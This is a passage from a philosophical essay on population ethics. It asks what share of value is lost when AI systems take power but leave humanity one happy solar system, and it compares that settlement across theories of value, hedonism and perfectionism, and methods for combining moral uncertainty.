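The critics replied that people judge a future by comparing it with the present. Missing out on galaxies that nobody owns is disappointing, but people are frightened of their lives getting much worse or ending. The critics also objected to the word "existential". A war is existential for a country if it could destroy the country, and using the word for slower growth would seem dishonest.

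Their best example was a civilisation that never leaves home for reasons unrelated to AI. Orbital debris might block the way to space, or people might decide that other galaxies cost too much to reach. If everyone flourished anyway, calling them doomed would seem odd. Yet such a world contains as much happiness as the settlement with AI, so any theory that counts only happiness must give the two the same score.

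Nesov answered that "the status quo" can mean what we have now or where we are heading. Suppose today's world, continued as it is, would be worth a tenth as much as the happy solar system. Compared with that, extinction loses everything and the settlement is a gain of 900%. Now suppose the status quo includes our prospects, and we have a 1% chance of using all 10^22 stars well. On a linear view those prospects are worth 10^20 happy solar systems, and the settlement loses all but one of them.

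The second reading has some intuitive support. If a guardian gives away a child's inheritance, the child has lost a fortune even if their daily life doesn't change. The critics' best answer is that the child exists, while nearly all the people who might have lived around other stars never will, so there is nobody to feel deprived. The disagreement about baselines therefore depends on the older question of whether it is bad when happy people never come into existence.

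One participant in the dispute suggested measuring futures in absolute terms. The unit would be the value of the happiest billion lives of 2024, and the bad category would cover futures worth no more than 1,000 units. If ten billion people were alive at a time and each lived a century, there would be 10^17 lives over a billion years, the figure Tarsney and Thomas (2024) use for humanity's future on Earth in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. If those lives were as happy as the happiest of 2024, they would be worth 100 million units. The settlement would therefore be well outside the bad category, which would still include extinction this century. This is a sensible way to judge whether a future is good, but it doesn't measure how much better the future might have been.

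Another participant defended Bostrom's category by arguing that total utilitarians care most about failing to achieve humanity's potential. This is close to what the critics suspected. If the category is useful only to total utilitarians, perhaps the graded measure is too.

### One settlement, several theories of value

The scale doesn't include a theory of value, so testing this suspicion means grading the settlement under several theories. Assume each star supports 10^17 lives and the best feasible future uses all 10^22 stars, for a total of 10^39 lives. Except where noted in the table, people are equally happy in both futures.

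| Theory of value | Value of the settlement | Share forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 10^-22 | almost 100% |
| Bounded, x/(x+1), with x in stars | 0.50 | 50% |
| Average wellbeing, counting all humans ever | 0.999999 | 0.0001% |
| Average wellbeing, counting past mammals too | 0.13 | 87% |
| Critical level, with everyone above it | 10^-22 | almost 100% |
| Critical level, with only the settlers below it | just under 0 | just over 100% |
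| Person-affecting, if one star is enough for people now alive | about 1 | about 0% |
| Only suffering counts | none | undefined |

On the total view, value is proportional to the number of stars put to use, so a future in which humans keep one star in 10^22 has one part in 10^22 of the possible value. That future would score even lower if someone could put the other stars to better use than we put ours.

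On the bounded view in the table, one star gives half of the maximum value and nine stars give 90%, which is already a near-best future. But a ceiling alone doesn't make the settlement good. Value also has to rise quickly enough for a single solar system to provide a large share of the maximum. With x/(x + 1,000,000), which has the same ceiling, one star provides only about a millionth of it.

On the average view, a world is as good as the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it. At first this looks ideal for the critics, since the settlers are as happy as anyone in the best feasible future. But the average includes the dead. If Z lives have already ended, and a future adds N more with higher average wellbeing, it raises the average in proportion to N/(Z + N). The value of the settlement is therefore

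[10^17 / (Z + 10^17)] ÷ [10^39 / (Z + 10^39)].

If the only past lives in the average are those of about 10^11 humans, the settlement loses only a millionth of the value. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the average should include other animals whose lives can go well or badly, and conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Including them raises the share lost to 87%. Including 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over 500 million years raises it to 99.98%.

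Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version of this result. As the population that our choices can't affect grows, the average view agrees more and more closely with a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average wellbeing. If far more than 10^39 lives exist beyond our reach, the settlement's value on the average view falls to about 10^-22, the same as on the total view. Tarsney and Thomas describe alien civilisations as entirely speculative, but we know that animals lived in Earth's past.

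A defender of the average view could count small animals for less. If each mammal counted as a fiftieth of a person, a weight the philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested for mice, the share forgone would fall to about 12%. The defender could instead ignore the past, but Tarsney and Thomas object that two people living at different times who accept the same theory and know the same facts could then work against each other and produce a result that both think worse. Either way, the critics can't rely on the average view, because what it implies about the solar system can depend on how many fish have ever lived.

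The critical-level rows show that views other than totalism also produce the extreme score. The score comes from adding up a separate contribution from each life, which Tarsney and Thomas call additivity. Prioritarian views, which give extra weight to the worse off, are additive too. If the settlers are one unit below the critical level and people in the best feasible future are one unit above it, the settlement counts as slightly worse than extinction.

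A person-affecting view leaves out people who never come to exist, and the eight billion or so alive now would lose almost nothing if one star met all their needs. But matter is finite, as Nesov points out, and more of it could support longer lives. Suppose these people could each live a billion good years in the solar system, or a trillion with more resources. If value is proportional to the length of a good life, the settlement has 0.001 of the value it could have had, a loss of 99.9% even on a person-affecting view. So someone can reject totalism and still agree with Nesov.

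### Where the scale breaks down

The lottery that defines the scale works only if the best feasible future is better than extinction. With V for the value that a theory gives an outcome, the lottery is equivalent to

v(F) = (V(F) − V(E)) / (V(B) − V(E)),

where B is the best feasible future and E is extinction. Greaves points out that fractions like this need no natural zero of value, because they use only differences. But the difference on the bottom has to be greater than zero.

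On a view that counts only suffering, no future can be better than painless extinction. If painless extinction is more than 0.01% likely, it is at the 99.99th percentile, which marks the best feasible future. The values 0 and 1 then mark equally good outcomes, so the formula divides by zero.

Choosing a different outcome for the top of the scale can make things worse. Suppose every settled star contains one unit of suffering, and someone gives a value of 1 to the future in which humans settle every star. The formula then gives extinction 0, the solar system 10^-22 and full settlement 1. A totalist would get the same numbers, but this person ranks the outcomes in the opposite order. They would report that the AI takeover destroyed almost 100% of future value even though, by their own standard, it prevented almost all of the suffering.

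Milder suffering-focused views can avoid this. MacAskill's draft estimate gives suffering roughly four to ten times as much weight as happiness. At ten times, a future is better than extinction if it contains more than ten times as much happiness as suffering.

The scale can also fail on a person-affecting view, depending on when extinction happens. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the argument for a general audience, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare futures with extinction "in a few hundred years". Everyone alive today would normally be dead by then, so on a person-affecting view extinction might be no loss. Extinction tomorrow would kill eight billion people, so the scale would work. A reader complained that the zero point was underspecified, since a violent end is worse than a painless one and a pleasant decline over a million years is better. The reply conceded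 that the definition should at least have said "near-term extinction".

Futures worse than extinction, where the share forgone is above 100%, cause less trouble. If the AI systems turned the solar system into a prison full of misery, humanity would be like an investor who buys shares with borrowed money and loses more than the original stake. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustrations, the worst feasible future is worth −1 on two views and −10,000 on a third view, which limits how good the future can be but not how bad. On the third view, the share forgone in that future is 1,000,100%. "Share" is a poor word for such a figure, but the numbers still measure the distances between futures correctly. Averages need more care, because on the third view a one in 10,000 chance of the worst future would cancel out a near-certainty of the best.

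### Whether a ceiling on value rescues the settlement

Of the views in the table, the bounded view supports the critics most. It agrees with common sense that the settlement is much better than nothing and that the galaxies would be worth something too. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view "easygoing" if many futures come close to the best one and "fussy" if few do. They argue that most bounded views are fussy, and so less favorable to the settlement than this one.

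Their argument starts with what the ceiling applies to, which is most naturally the value of the whole universe. The universe may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost a straight line over a small range. Suppose A stars elsewhere already support flourishing life, and a universe with x such stars has value x/(x+1). If A is tiny compared with 10^22, the value of the settlement is about 1/(A + 2). This is a half if A is zero and 1% if A is 98. If A is 10^24, the settlement's value is about 10^-22, just as on the total view.

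This is a strong argument against a ceiling on the whole universe's value, unless the universe is almost empty. Such a ceiling is also odd because it makes the importance of what happens to us depend on aliens we can never meet. A critic could avoid both problems by applying the ceiling only to the difference that humanity makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. If the ceiling applies only to humanity's difference, what happens inside the bubble matters however many other bubbles there are.

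They object that these views can prefer a plan that gives the universe worse odds. Suppose the rest of the universe has either no flourishing stars or exactly one, with equal probability. Plan A adds two stars in either case, for a total of two or three. Plan B adds 3.1 if there are none and 1.1 if there is one, for a total of 3.1 or 2.1. Plan B clearly gives the universe better odds. But if we apply x/(x+1) only to what humanity adds, plan A scores higher, averaging 0.667 to plan B's 0.640. This is a real drawback. But it arises in the example because what humanity can add depends on what exists elsewhere, and it isn't obvious that choices about AI have that feature.

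A view of this kind also needs a rule for combining good and bad things. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more natural to apply the curve to each separately and then subtract. If humanity filled all 10^22 stars and a single one went badly, the good would be worth almost 1 and the bad would subtract a half, leaving the universe no better than our small settlement would be with no suffering. One star in 10^22 is the same fraction as about four millionths of a cent out of the world's $400 trillion of wealth.

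The settlement scores surprisingly high on this view. If 1% of the solar system's resources went to bad things, it would still be worth 0.49, while a civilisation that filled the universe and ruined ten stars would be worth only 0.09. If there were no limit to how bad things could get, and each ruined star subtracted one unit, that civilisation would be worth −9 and the share forgone would be 1,000%. Separate counting therefore makes it extremely hard for large civilisations to score well, but it also gives the critics a reason not to regret the lost galaxies very much.

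The remaining option is to subtract the bad from the good and apply the curve to the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that this probably produces an easygoing view, as long as the ceiling is low and applies only to the difference humanity makes. A universe with one ruined star is then almost perfect. Their main objection is that tiny changes can matter far too much. If enough galaxies of bliss exactly balance a million galaxies of torment, the total is zero. Adding one happy solar system raises the value to a half, the same as if that solar system were all that existed.

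A reader of the summary proposed avoiding this by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. In the balanced universe the average is close to zero, so one more star of happy inhabitants changes almost nothing. The reply agreed that this worked and credited the basic idea to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. But the ceiling would still have to apply only to the difference humanity makes, and the view would probably favour extinction, because the worst futures could be far worse than the best ones are good. The reader accepted these as important weaknesses but still leaned towards totalism.

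MacAskill and Moorhouse call the easygoing views a narrow slice of the possible ones. The slice is narrow in that such a view must make several particular choices, each with a drawback. But the number of combinations that fail doesn't show how likely the remaining ones are to be right. Someone who is confident that a happy solar system has a substantial share of the value worth having already has evidence for the narrow slice, and must weigh it against the problems with plans A and B and with the balanced galaxies. The linear view also has a drawback, since it values the happy solar system at 10^-22. MacAskill and Moorhouse show that easygoing views are hard to construct, but they leave open whether people should give up the judgement that makes them want one.

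### Combining theories, and outcomes that don't compare

Many people are unsure which theory is right, and linear views can gain an advantage from this uncertainty. Someone with equal confidence in the total view and x/(x+1) might average 10^-22 and 0.5 and give the settlement a value of 0.25. That average assumes the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same under both theories. The scale doesn't support this assumption, because 0 and 1 are only labels for outcomes within each theory.

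MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this method with an example from astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under the simple average, anyone who learned this would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions whose effects hadn't changed. Under the methods they find more plausible, more is at stake on unbounded views, so those views have most of the influence when every option is better than extinction. They call such comparisons "very thorny" and mention a counterargument. Someone who held an unbounded view, but didn't yet know what the world was like, would want to save that view's influence for worlds where far more value was possible than in ours, which would leave it little influence here.

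Totalism can gain influence over the final figure through the rule for combining theories, but not through the scale. Anyone who publishes a single figure for the share of value forgone under a mixture of theories has used such a rule, and readers need to know which one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that all outcomes can be compared, which they call a "very substantive" assumption. If a theory can't rank the settlement against any gamble between extinction and the best feasible future, the lottery can't assign the settlement a value. Thomas (2018), in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, argues that allowing vague or indeterminate comparisons widens the range of acceptable theories, so this problem may affect more than a few eccentric ones. Several proofs in population ethics show that no theory can satisfy all of a short list of attractive conditions, and giving up complete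 comparability may be one of the less objectionable responses.

A weaker form of the scale is often still possible. Tarsney and Thomas note that an incomplete theory can often be represented by a set of value functions, where one outcome is better than another only if every function in the set agrees. If the set contained x/(x+1) and x/(x+100), the share of value forgone under the settlement would range from 50% to 99%. That range is less convenient than a single number, but it better reflects the view of someone who can't choose between the two functions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite work by the philosopher Erik Carlson showing that some incomplete theories still allow exact ratios.

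### Critics who reject the ranking

The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), makes an objection that applies to every row of the table. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, typically hold that an additional person with a good enough life makes the world better. Many people instead have what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, that what matters is how well people live and not how many there are. Crary argues that the question dividing these views is empty, because it assumes that someone could measure wellbeing from a detached "point of view of the universe". On Crary's account, people can't understand an injustice without knowing its history and the social arrangements that keep it going. Applied to the settlement, this would mean asking how the AI systems came to power and what their rule does to the people under it before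 counting how many stars humans keep.

Crary also objects that a focus on extinction makes other disasters look small, including climate change that kills billions but leaves survivors to rebuild. The linear version of the graded measure has this problem in an extreme form. If eight billion people died and humanity later recovered fully, the direct loss would be eight billion lives out of 10^39, or less than one part in 10^29. On a person-affecting view, the same disaster could destroy nearly everything that matters.

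Non-totalists can answer part of this well by applying the scale with their own theory of value, as the table does, and many would still find it useful. Greaves observes that even people who don't think early extinction very bad are likely to want a term for disasters such as a permanent totalitarian takeover. They would need a different benchmark, because they wouldn't consider a disaster terrible just for being "nearly as bad as extinction". For someone who welcomed extinction because of what humans do to animals, for example, Greaves suggests measuring only how much of the value of human lives a disaster destroys.

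That reply doesn't address someone who rejects impartial rankings altogether. MacAskill argues that even such a person needs some substitute for "better" to explain why a trillion tortured people would be worse than a billion somewhat unhappy ones. This is plausible, but it supports only ranking outcomes, not assigning each a share of value. Someone could think the settlement is better than extinction and worse than a future in which humans are free to leave the solar system, yet be unable to say what fraction of the value it loses.

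## A future of contented minds that achieve nothing

People can agree about how many lives a future should hold and still disagree about what makes each life good. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with "happiness machines", beings that live in bliss but have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. Suppose AI systems fill every reachable galaxy with these beings, who feel no pain and have everything they want, but have no friends, learn nothing and never attempt anything difficult.

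According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. A hedonist might therefore grade this future 0.95, short of 1 only because bliss could be produced more efficiently. An objective-list theory also counts goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Someone who gives those goods nearly all the weight might grade the same future 0.02.

Counting other goods besides pleasure is not enough to produce that low grade. If pleasure were one of four equally weighted goods and the theory added them up, a future with full marks for pleasure and none for the other three would get 0.25. The grade gets close to zero only if pleasure has very little weight or counts only in combination with the other goods.

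On the preference-satisfaction theory, a life goes well when people get what they want. The contented minds want only to go on feeling as they do, and they get it. How much that is worth depends on how we compare satisfaction between beings. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) considers a zero-one rule, which gives everyone 0 in their worst possible situation and 1 in their best. He objects that society could then raise its total by teaching people to have simple desires, because they would need less to come close to their maximum. The contented minds are an extreme case of this. Other ways of comparing would favour beings with stronger or richer desires, so a supporter of this theory could defend almost any grade between the hedonist's and the perfectionist's.

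In the reverse case, people fill the galaxies, compose music, raise families and spend decades on hard problems. An objective-list theorist might grade this future 0.95. But if the same resources could have produced fifty times as much pleasure in happiness machines, a hedonist would grade it about 0.02, even if these lives were happier than any today. To the hedonist, the lost value is entirely pleasure that someone else could have had.

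MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that theories which agree about hospitals and schools disagree sharply here because philosophers fitted them all to much the same intuitions about ordinary cases. The theories can still diverge widely on unfamiliar cases, just as different curves can pass through the same few points and diverge beyond them.

### What perfectionists count as good

In *Perfectionism*, Hurka (1993) broadly defines philosophical perfectionism as the view that the right thing to do is whatever most promotes objective human goods such as knowledge, achievement and deep personal relations. These are good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. In an encyclopedia entry with the same title, Hurka (2021) describes a narrower version, in which these things are good because they develop capacities fundamental to human nature.

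The contented minds are a problem for the narrower version of perfectionism. They aren't human, and if each kind of being should develop its own nature, a mind whose whole nature is to feel bliss may already be perfect. A perfectionist who simply lists the goods avoids this problem but has to explain why the list includes friendship but not bliss.

The list also needs weights. Derek Parfit suggested, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), that a change that takes away one of "the best things in life" is for the worse, even if it greatly benefits the people it affects. On this view, no amount of bliss could make up for the end of friendship or great music.

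With such absolute priority, the lottery that defines the scale could not grade the contented future. Even a one in a billion chance of the accomplished future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of the contented one, so no probability would make the gamble and the guarantee equally good. The closest available grade for the contented future would be 0, the same as extinction, although it is better than extinction.

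Parfit admitted that the view was open to counterexamples. For example, seeing a Picasso may be better than seeing a Braque, but it can't be infinitely better. A perfectionist can instead give the best things a large but finite weight. If one galaxy of accomplished lives is worth 50 galaxies of bliss, the contented future gets a value of 1/50, or 0.02. But then 51 galaxies of bliss are worth more than one of accomplished lives, and Parfit's suggestion would have ruled out that kind of trade.

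Perfectionists also disagree about how good a future full of achievement would be. On an extreme view associated with Nietzsche, only the excellence of a few great individuals counts, so a galaxy full of happy amateurs would add no value. Many contemporary perfectionists are pluralists who think very different lives can be equally good, or that nobody can rank a life rich in friendship against one rich in understanding. A pluralist could give high grades to a wide variety of futures.

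A hedonist can use the graded measure and give the top grade to a future of contented minds that achieve nothing, so the measure isn't perfectionist about what has value. It is demanding in form, because it compares every future with the best feasible one, but it doesn't require anyone to aim for that future. Some perfectionists say that a successful life needs only enough friendship, knowledge and beauty. If they mean that more would add no value, many futures will get a grade near 1. They may mean only that nobody has a duty to seek more, in which case the grade will still show a loss, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

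### Whether public institutions may use such a standard

Rawls says that the superiority of one person's work over another's is often beyond question, but he objects to basing institutions on such judgements. Rawls asks what principles people would agree on if they didn't know their own place in society or their own ideals. They would not agree to maximise excellence, because they might then lose their religious freedom or some other liberty. A government that followed Rawls could not tax people to support opera just because opera is intrinsically valuable, though citizens could agree to tax themselves for it.

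Rawls also thinks standards of excellence are too unsettled to use in public decisions. People tend to appeal to them when they can't show that a practice harms anyone, as when they want the law to forbid a sexual relationship they call degrading.

Hurka replies that perfectionism threatens liberty only on some lists of goods. If autonomy is on the list, perfectionism favours liberty, and a perfectionist could oppose the contented future for that reason. This answers the charge that perfectionists must be illiberal, but it doesn't fully answer Rawls, who wants equal liberty to be secure even when unequal liberty would produce more excellence. A perfectionist who counts autonomy as a good might still favour giving a gifted few more rights than everyone else if that would increase the total.

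The same objection would apply to an agency that justified its policies by a hedonist grade, because Rawls rejects utilitarian as well as perfectionist principles as a basis for equal liberty. He opposes having institutions maximise the good as defined by any single account.

Defenders of the measure can reply that every policy takes some stand on value. A government may subsidise happiness machines, ban them or leave them to the market, and each choice affects how many there will be. That is true, but many defenders of neutrality ask only that the state's reasons be neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version on which the state may not justify its actions by appealing to ideas of the good that reasonable people dispute. A ban on happiness machines could pass this test if the state imposed it to protect the electricity supply.

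Neutral reasons may not settle how much of the universe the contented minds should get, though. Rawls's argument is about moral persons, who have a coherent set of aims and a capacity for a sense of justice, and happiness machines might have neither. Someone would have to decide whether their bliss gives them any claim on resources, which seems hard to do without a view about what bliss is worth. The reply therefore succeeds for some of the largest decisions about the future, but it does not give a government general permission to favour one way of life over another among its citizens.

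MacAskill's own proposal is closer to Rawls than the word "eutopia" suggests. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would aim instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. It would probably have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. A hedonist and a perfectionist could both support that for now, much as people with different plans can all want an education.

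### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

The hedonist who graded this future at 0.95 assumed that the designers came close to the best feelings any arrangement of matter can produce. If another arrangement of the same matter would feel a thousand times better, even a hedonist should grade the contented future at about 0.001.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think such gaps are likely. They argue that value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, so a few uses are enormously better than nearly all the others. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow this pattern. Five months later, MacAskill was more cautious. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which he wrote with Assadi, treats a thousandfold gap as an open question.

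An argument for the gap has to compare the best uses of resources with the uses that future civilisations are likely to choose. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that doesn't establish the gap, because civilisations don't arrange matter at random. General Motors makes working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

Most of the evidence comes from human feelings. Besides Bertrand Russell's remark about love, MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with epilepsy. If the bliss lasted ten seconds, that would mean trading about 30 million seconds of life for each second of bliss. They sensibly suspect hyperbole, and doubt that either writer would have made the trade.

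The figures on intense experiences come from a small survey. For *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) paid people on the online platform Mechanical Turk $1.75 each to recall their most and second most intense pleasures and pains. After removing likely bots, they had 97 respondents. The median answer was that the most intense experience was twice as intense as the second, for both pleasure and pain. If each step down the ranking halved the intensity, seven steps would cover a hundredfold range and ten a thousandfold range.

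But nobody asked about the lower steps, and the respondents' other answers implied a much smaller difference. On a scale from 0 to 10, their greatest pleasures averaged 9.3 and their second greatest 8.4, a ratio of 1.1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think people run out of room near the top of the scale and squeeze their strongest experiences together, but they acknowledge that people may equally exaggerate when asked how many times better an experience was. Even a thousandfold range between the mildest and strongest human pleasures wouldn't show that the best use of a galaxy is a thousand times better than the likely ones.

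Psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, gives some evidence on the other side. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people notice is a fixed fraction of what is already there. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need about 20 extra grams to notice a change in a kilogram. Gustav Fechner interpreted this law to mean that sensation grows logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in a stimulus adds the same amount of feeling. If pleasure works like this, a future civilisation that gave each mind a thousand times the stimulus would get far less than a thousand times the pleasure.

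Berkovich and Meiran found in *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws* that pleasant feelings obey Weber's law, but unpleasant feelings did not follow it in that study, which asked about pleasantness. When Berkovich and Meiran (2024) asked directly about negative feelings, only the unpleasant ones followed the law. They conclude that the law holds for both kinds of feeling if researchers ask about each directly. The first study had few participants, almost all young women, and its pictures could evoke only a limited range of intensities, according to PsyPost's *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law*.

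The step from Weber's law to small differences in pleasure is also uncertain. *Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* notes that Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of psychology, thought the law described how people judge sensations rather than the sensations themselves. If he was right, a pleasure could grow a great deal without people easily noticing. MacAskill and Assadi add that pleasure might rise slowly within each kind of experience and still differ hugely between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding a baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

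They also describe a choice between ten guaranteed years as good as the best experiences of your life and a gamble. The gamble gives you a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times as good as your own best, the gamble would have the higher expected value. Most people would probably take the guarantee, though they may be unable to imagine how good the best possible experience would be. Humans didn't evolve to feel as good as possible, so other minds might have far better experiences.

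None of this comes close to establishing a thousandfold gap, but it doesn't rule one out. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that uncertainty is enough, because anyone who thinks value might be fat-tailed should have a fat-tailed expectation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best use is 1,000 times as good as a typical one, and a 90% chance that it is only twice as good. If the typical use is worth 1 in both cases, the best use is worth about 102 on average. But if the best use is worth 1 in both cases, the typical use is worth 0.45 on average, which makes the best only about 2.2 times as good. The results differ only because of the choice of unit.

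### Averaging the hedonist's grade with the perfectionist's

Someone who is equally confident in hedonism and perfectionism faces the same choice of unit. The contented future is worth 0.95 on hedonism, a loss of 5%, and 0.02 on perfectionism, a loss of 98%. These grades average 0.485, a loss of 51.5%. The problem with this average, as with the happy solar system, is that a value of 1 need not mean the same amount of good on both theories. Neither a hedonist nor a perfectionist would accept the result, but that alone is no objection, since an average need not match any of the values averaged, as with the average die roll of 3.5.

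Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by ten leaves its rankings as they were but changes the average. Let p be the credence in a theory, L the share of value it counts as lost, and s its stakes, meaning the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future. The combined loss is

(p₁s₁L₁ + p₂s₂L₂) / (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂).

With equal credence in hedonism and perfectionism, the loss is (0.05 + 9.8)/11, or about 90%, if perfectionism's stakes are ten times hedonism's, and about 13% if the ratio is reversed.

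Scaling every theory's values from 0 to 1 and averaging them applies the zero-one rule to theories instead of people. The average favours theories that are easy to satisfy, just as the original rule favours people with simple desires. Rawls points out that other rules look equally fair and can lead to different decisions, which makes choosing between them a moral question.

MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer two other methods. Variance normalisation scales each theory so that its values have the same spread across a fixed range of futures. Suppose half of all futures have roughly full value under hedonism but only 1% do under perfectionism, and the rest have almost no value under each theory. The standard deviations are then 0.5 and 0.1, so perfectionism's stakes become about five times as large after normalisation, and the loss in the contented future is about 83%. If hedonism were the theory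 with fewer high-value futures, the loss would be about 20%.

In their other method, the common unit is something that two theories value equally. A hedonist and our perfectionist might agree on the value of a galaxy of bliss. The perfectionist thinks a galaxy of accomplished lives is worth 50 times as much, so perfectionism's stakes are nearly 50 times as large and the loss is about 96%. This unit would not be available if the perfectionist thought bliss was worthless.

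The method used to compare value across moral theories can reverse a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They divide their confidence equally among three theories that differ on whether good and bad have limits. Averaging grades on the 0-to-1 scale strongly favours the cautious plan and rates the ambitious one far worse than extinction. Variance normalisation puts the cautious plan slightly ahead, while the common-unit method puts the ambitious plan far ahead.

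MacAskill and Assadi list five methods and report no consensus on which is right, or even on whether such comparisons mean anything. They also warn about methods that give more influence to theories with larger stakes. For example, one version of perfectionism might value accomplishment at 50 times bliss, another at 5,000 times, another at 500,000 times, and so on without end. If each version is a tenth as likely as the one before, each contributes ten times as much to the average, and the total has no limit.

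### Reporting one grade per theory

The alternative is not to average at all. This table gives invented grades for four futures, separately in the first two columns of figures and averaged in the last two. In the third future, each kind of life gets half the galaxies. In the fourth, every life combines great pleasure with friendship and achievement but has somewhat less of each than a specialized life could have.

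| Future | Hedonism | Perfectionism | Average with equal stakes | Average with perfectionism's stakes ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented minds | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.485 | 0.10 |
| Accomplished lives | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.485 | 0.87 |
| Half of each | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| Lives with both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With equal stakes, the first three futures have the same average, although a hedonist and a perfectionist would both see large differences between them. If perfectionism's stakes are ten times larger, the accomplished future's average rises above the combined one's. The separate grades don't change with the stakes.

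They also expose a problem with the 51.5% loss, which is measured against a future that both hedonists and perfectionists would give full marks. Such a future may be impossible to build. If lives with both contentment and achievement are the best achievable on the equal-stakes average, the contented future has 0.485/0.70, or about 69%, of the available value, and the loss is only 31%.

Grading each future separately under each theory settles some choices without an exchange rate between the theories. Lives with both contentment and achievement are better than an even split of the galaxies on either theory, and all four futures are better than extinction. But a government choosing between contented minds and lives with both would still have to decide how much to trust hedonism. Whoever draws up the table of grades also chooses which theories to include, and one column for hedonism beside five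 for varieties of perfectionism could make the contented future look like an almost unanimous failure.

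## A certain good future against a small chance of the best one

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia, their peaceful world of a hundred billion happy, free people, with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in human extinction. Most people would take the guarantee. But a linear view, on which value keeps rising in proportion to the resources used well, ranks the gamble far higher.

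Common-sense utopia uses about one star out of the 10^22 that humanity could reach. If people are equally happy there and in the best future, then on a linear view it has 10^-22 of the best future's value. A near-best future has at least 0.9 of that value, so a 0.001% chance of one is worth at least 0.000009, which is 9 × 10^16 times as much as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Even if common-sense utopia filled the Milky Way, one of 20 billion reachable galaxies, the 0.001% chance would still be worth 180,000 times as much.

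The margin depends on how low the good world is graded. In a separate illustration, MacAskill and Moorhouse give common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on an unbounded view. The guarantee would then be worth about eleven times as much as the gamble, and the gamble would be better only if its chance of success were above 0.011%. This hardly weakens the objection, because few people who refuse a 0.001% chance would accept a 0.02% chance.

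Trades like this also come up outside thought experiments. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, discusses Bostrom's most conservative estimate of how many people could live in the future. That estimate implies that cutting existential risk by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives. Anyone who made that trade would almost certainly let 100,000 people die for nothing.

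### What a grade of 2% means

Suppose someone gives a pleasant future a value of 0.02. By the definition of the scale, that future is as good as a lottery with a 2% chance of the best feasible future and a 98% chance of extinction. A lottery with a 3% chance of the best feasible future and a 97% chance of extinction is therefore better than a guarantee of the pleasant future. If they find the 3% lottery appalling, they should give the pleasant future a higher value.

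But someone can refuse long shots and still give common-sense utopia a very low grade. Preferring it to a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future only requires grading it above 0.00001. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi report a stronger intuition, that a guarantee of common-sense utopia is at least as good as a 0.1% chance of any possible future, with painless extinction otherwise. That intuition requires a grade of at least 0.001, which still allows a loss of 99.9% of the best feasible future's value. To call common-sense utopia mostly great, they would also have to turn down a 49% chance of the best feasible future.

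"2% as good" can also mean two different things. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that some philosophers believe there are facts about how much better one outcome is than another, independent of anyone's views about gambles. Others, including John Broome, think the question is at best ambiguous and use gambles to define what it means. If there are independent facts, a future could have 2% of the best future's value and still be much better than the 2% lottery, because the lottery is so risky, but this is impossible if gambles define the amounts. MacAskill and Moorhouse define their scale by gambles, so "98% of the value is lost" is partly a judgement about risk, although it sounds like a measurement of how much value is missing.

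One might hope that a scale running from 0 to 1 would stop enormous goods from swamping everything else. It doesn't, because the good world's grade shrinks as the best feasible future improves:

| Value of the best feasible future, in common-sense utopias | Grade of common-sense utopia | Chance of the best at which the gamble wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | above 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | above 0.1% |
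| 10^22 | 10^-22 | above one in 10^22 |

Dividing every value by the same number doesn't change any of the comparisons.

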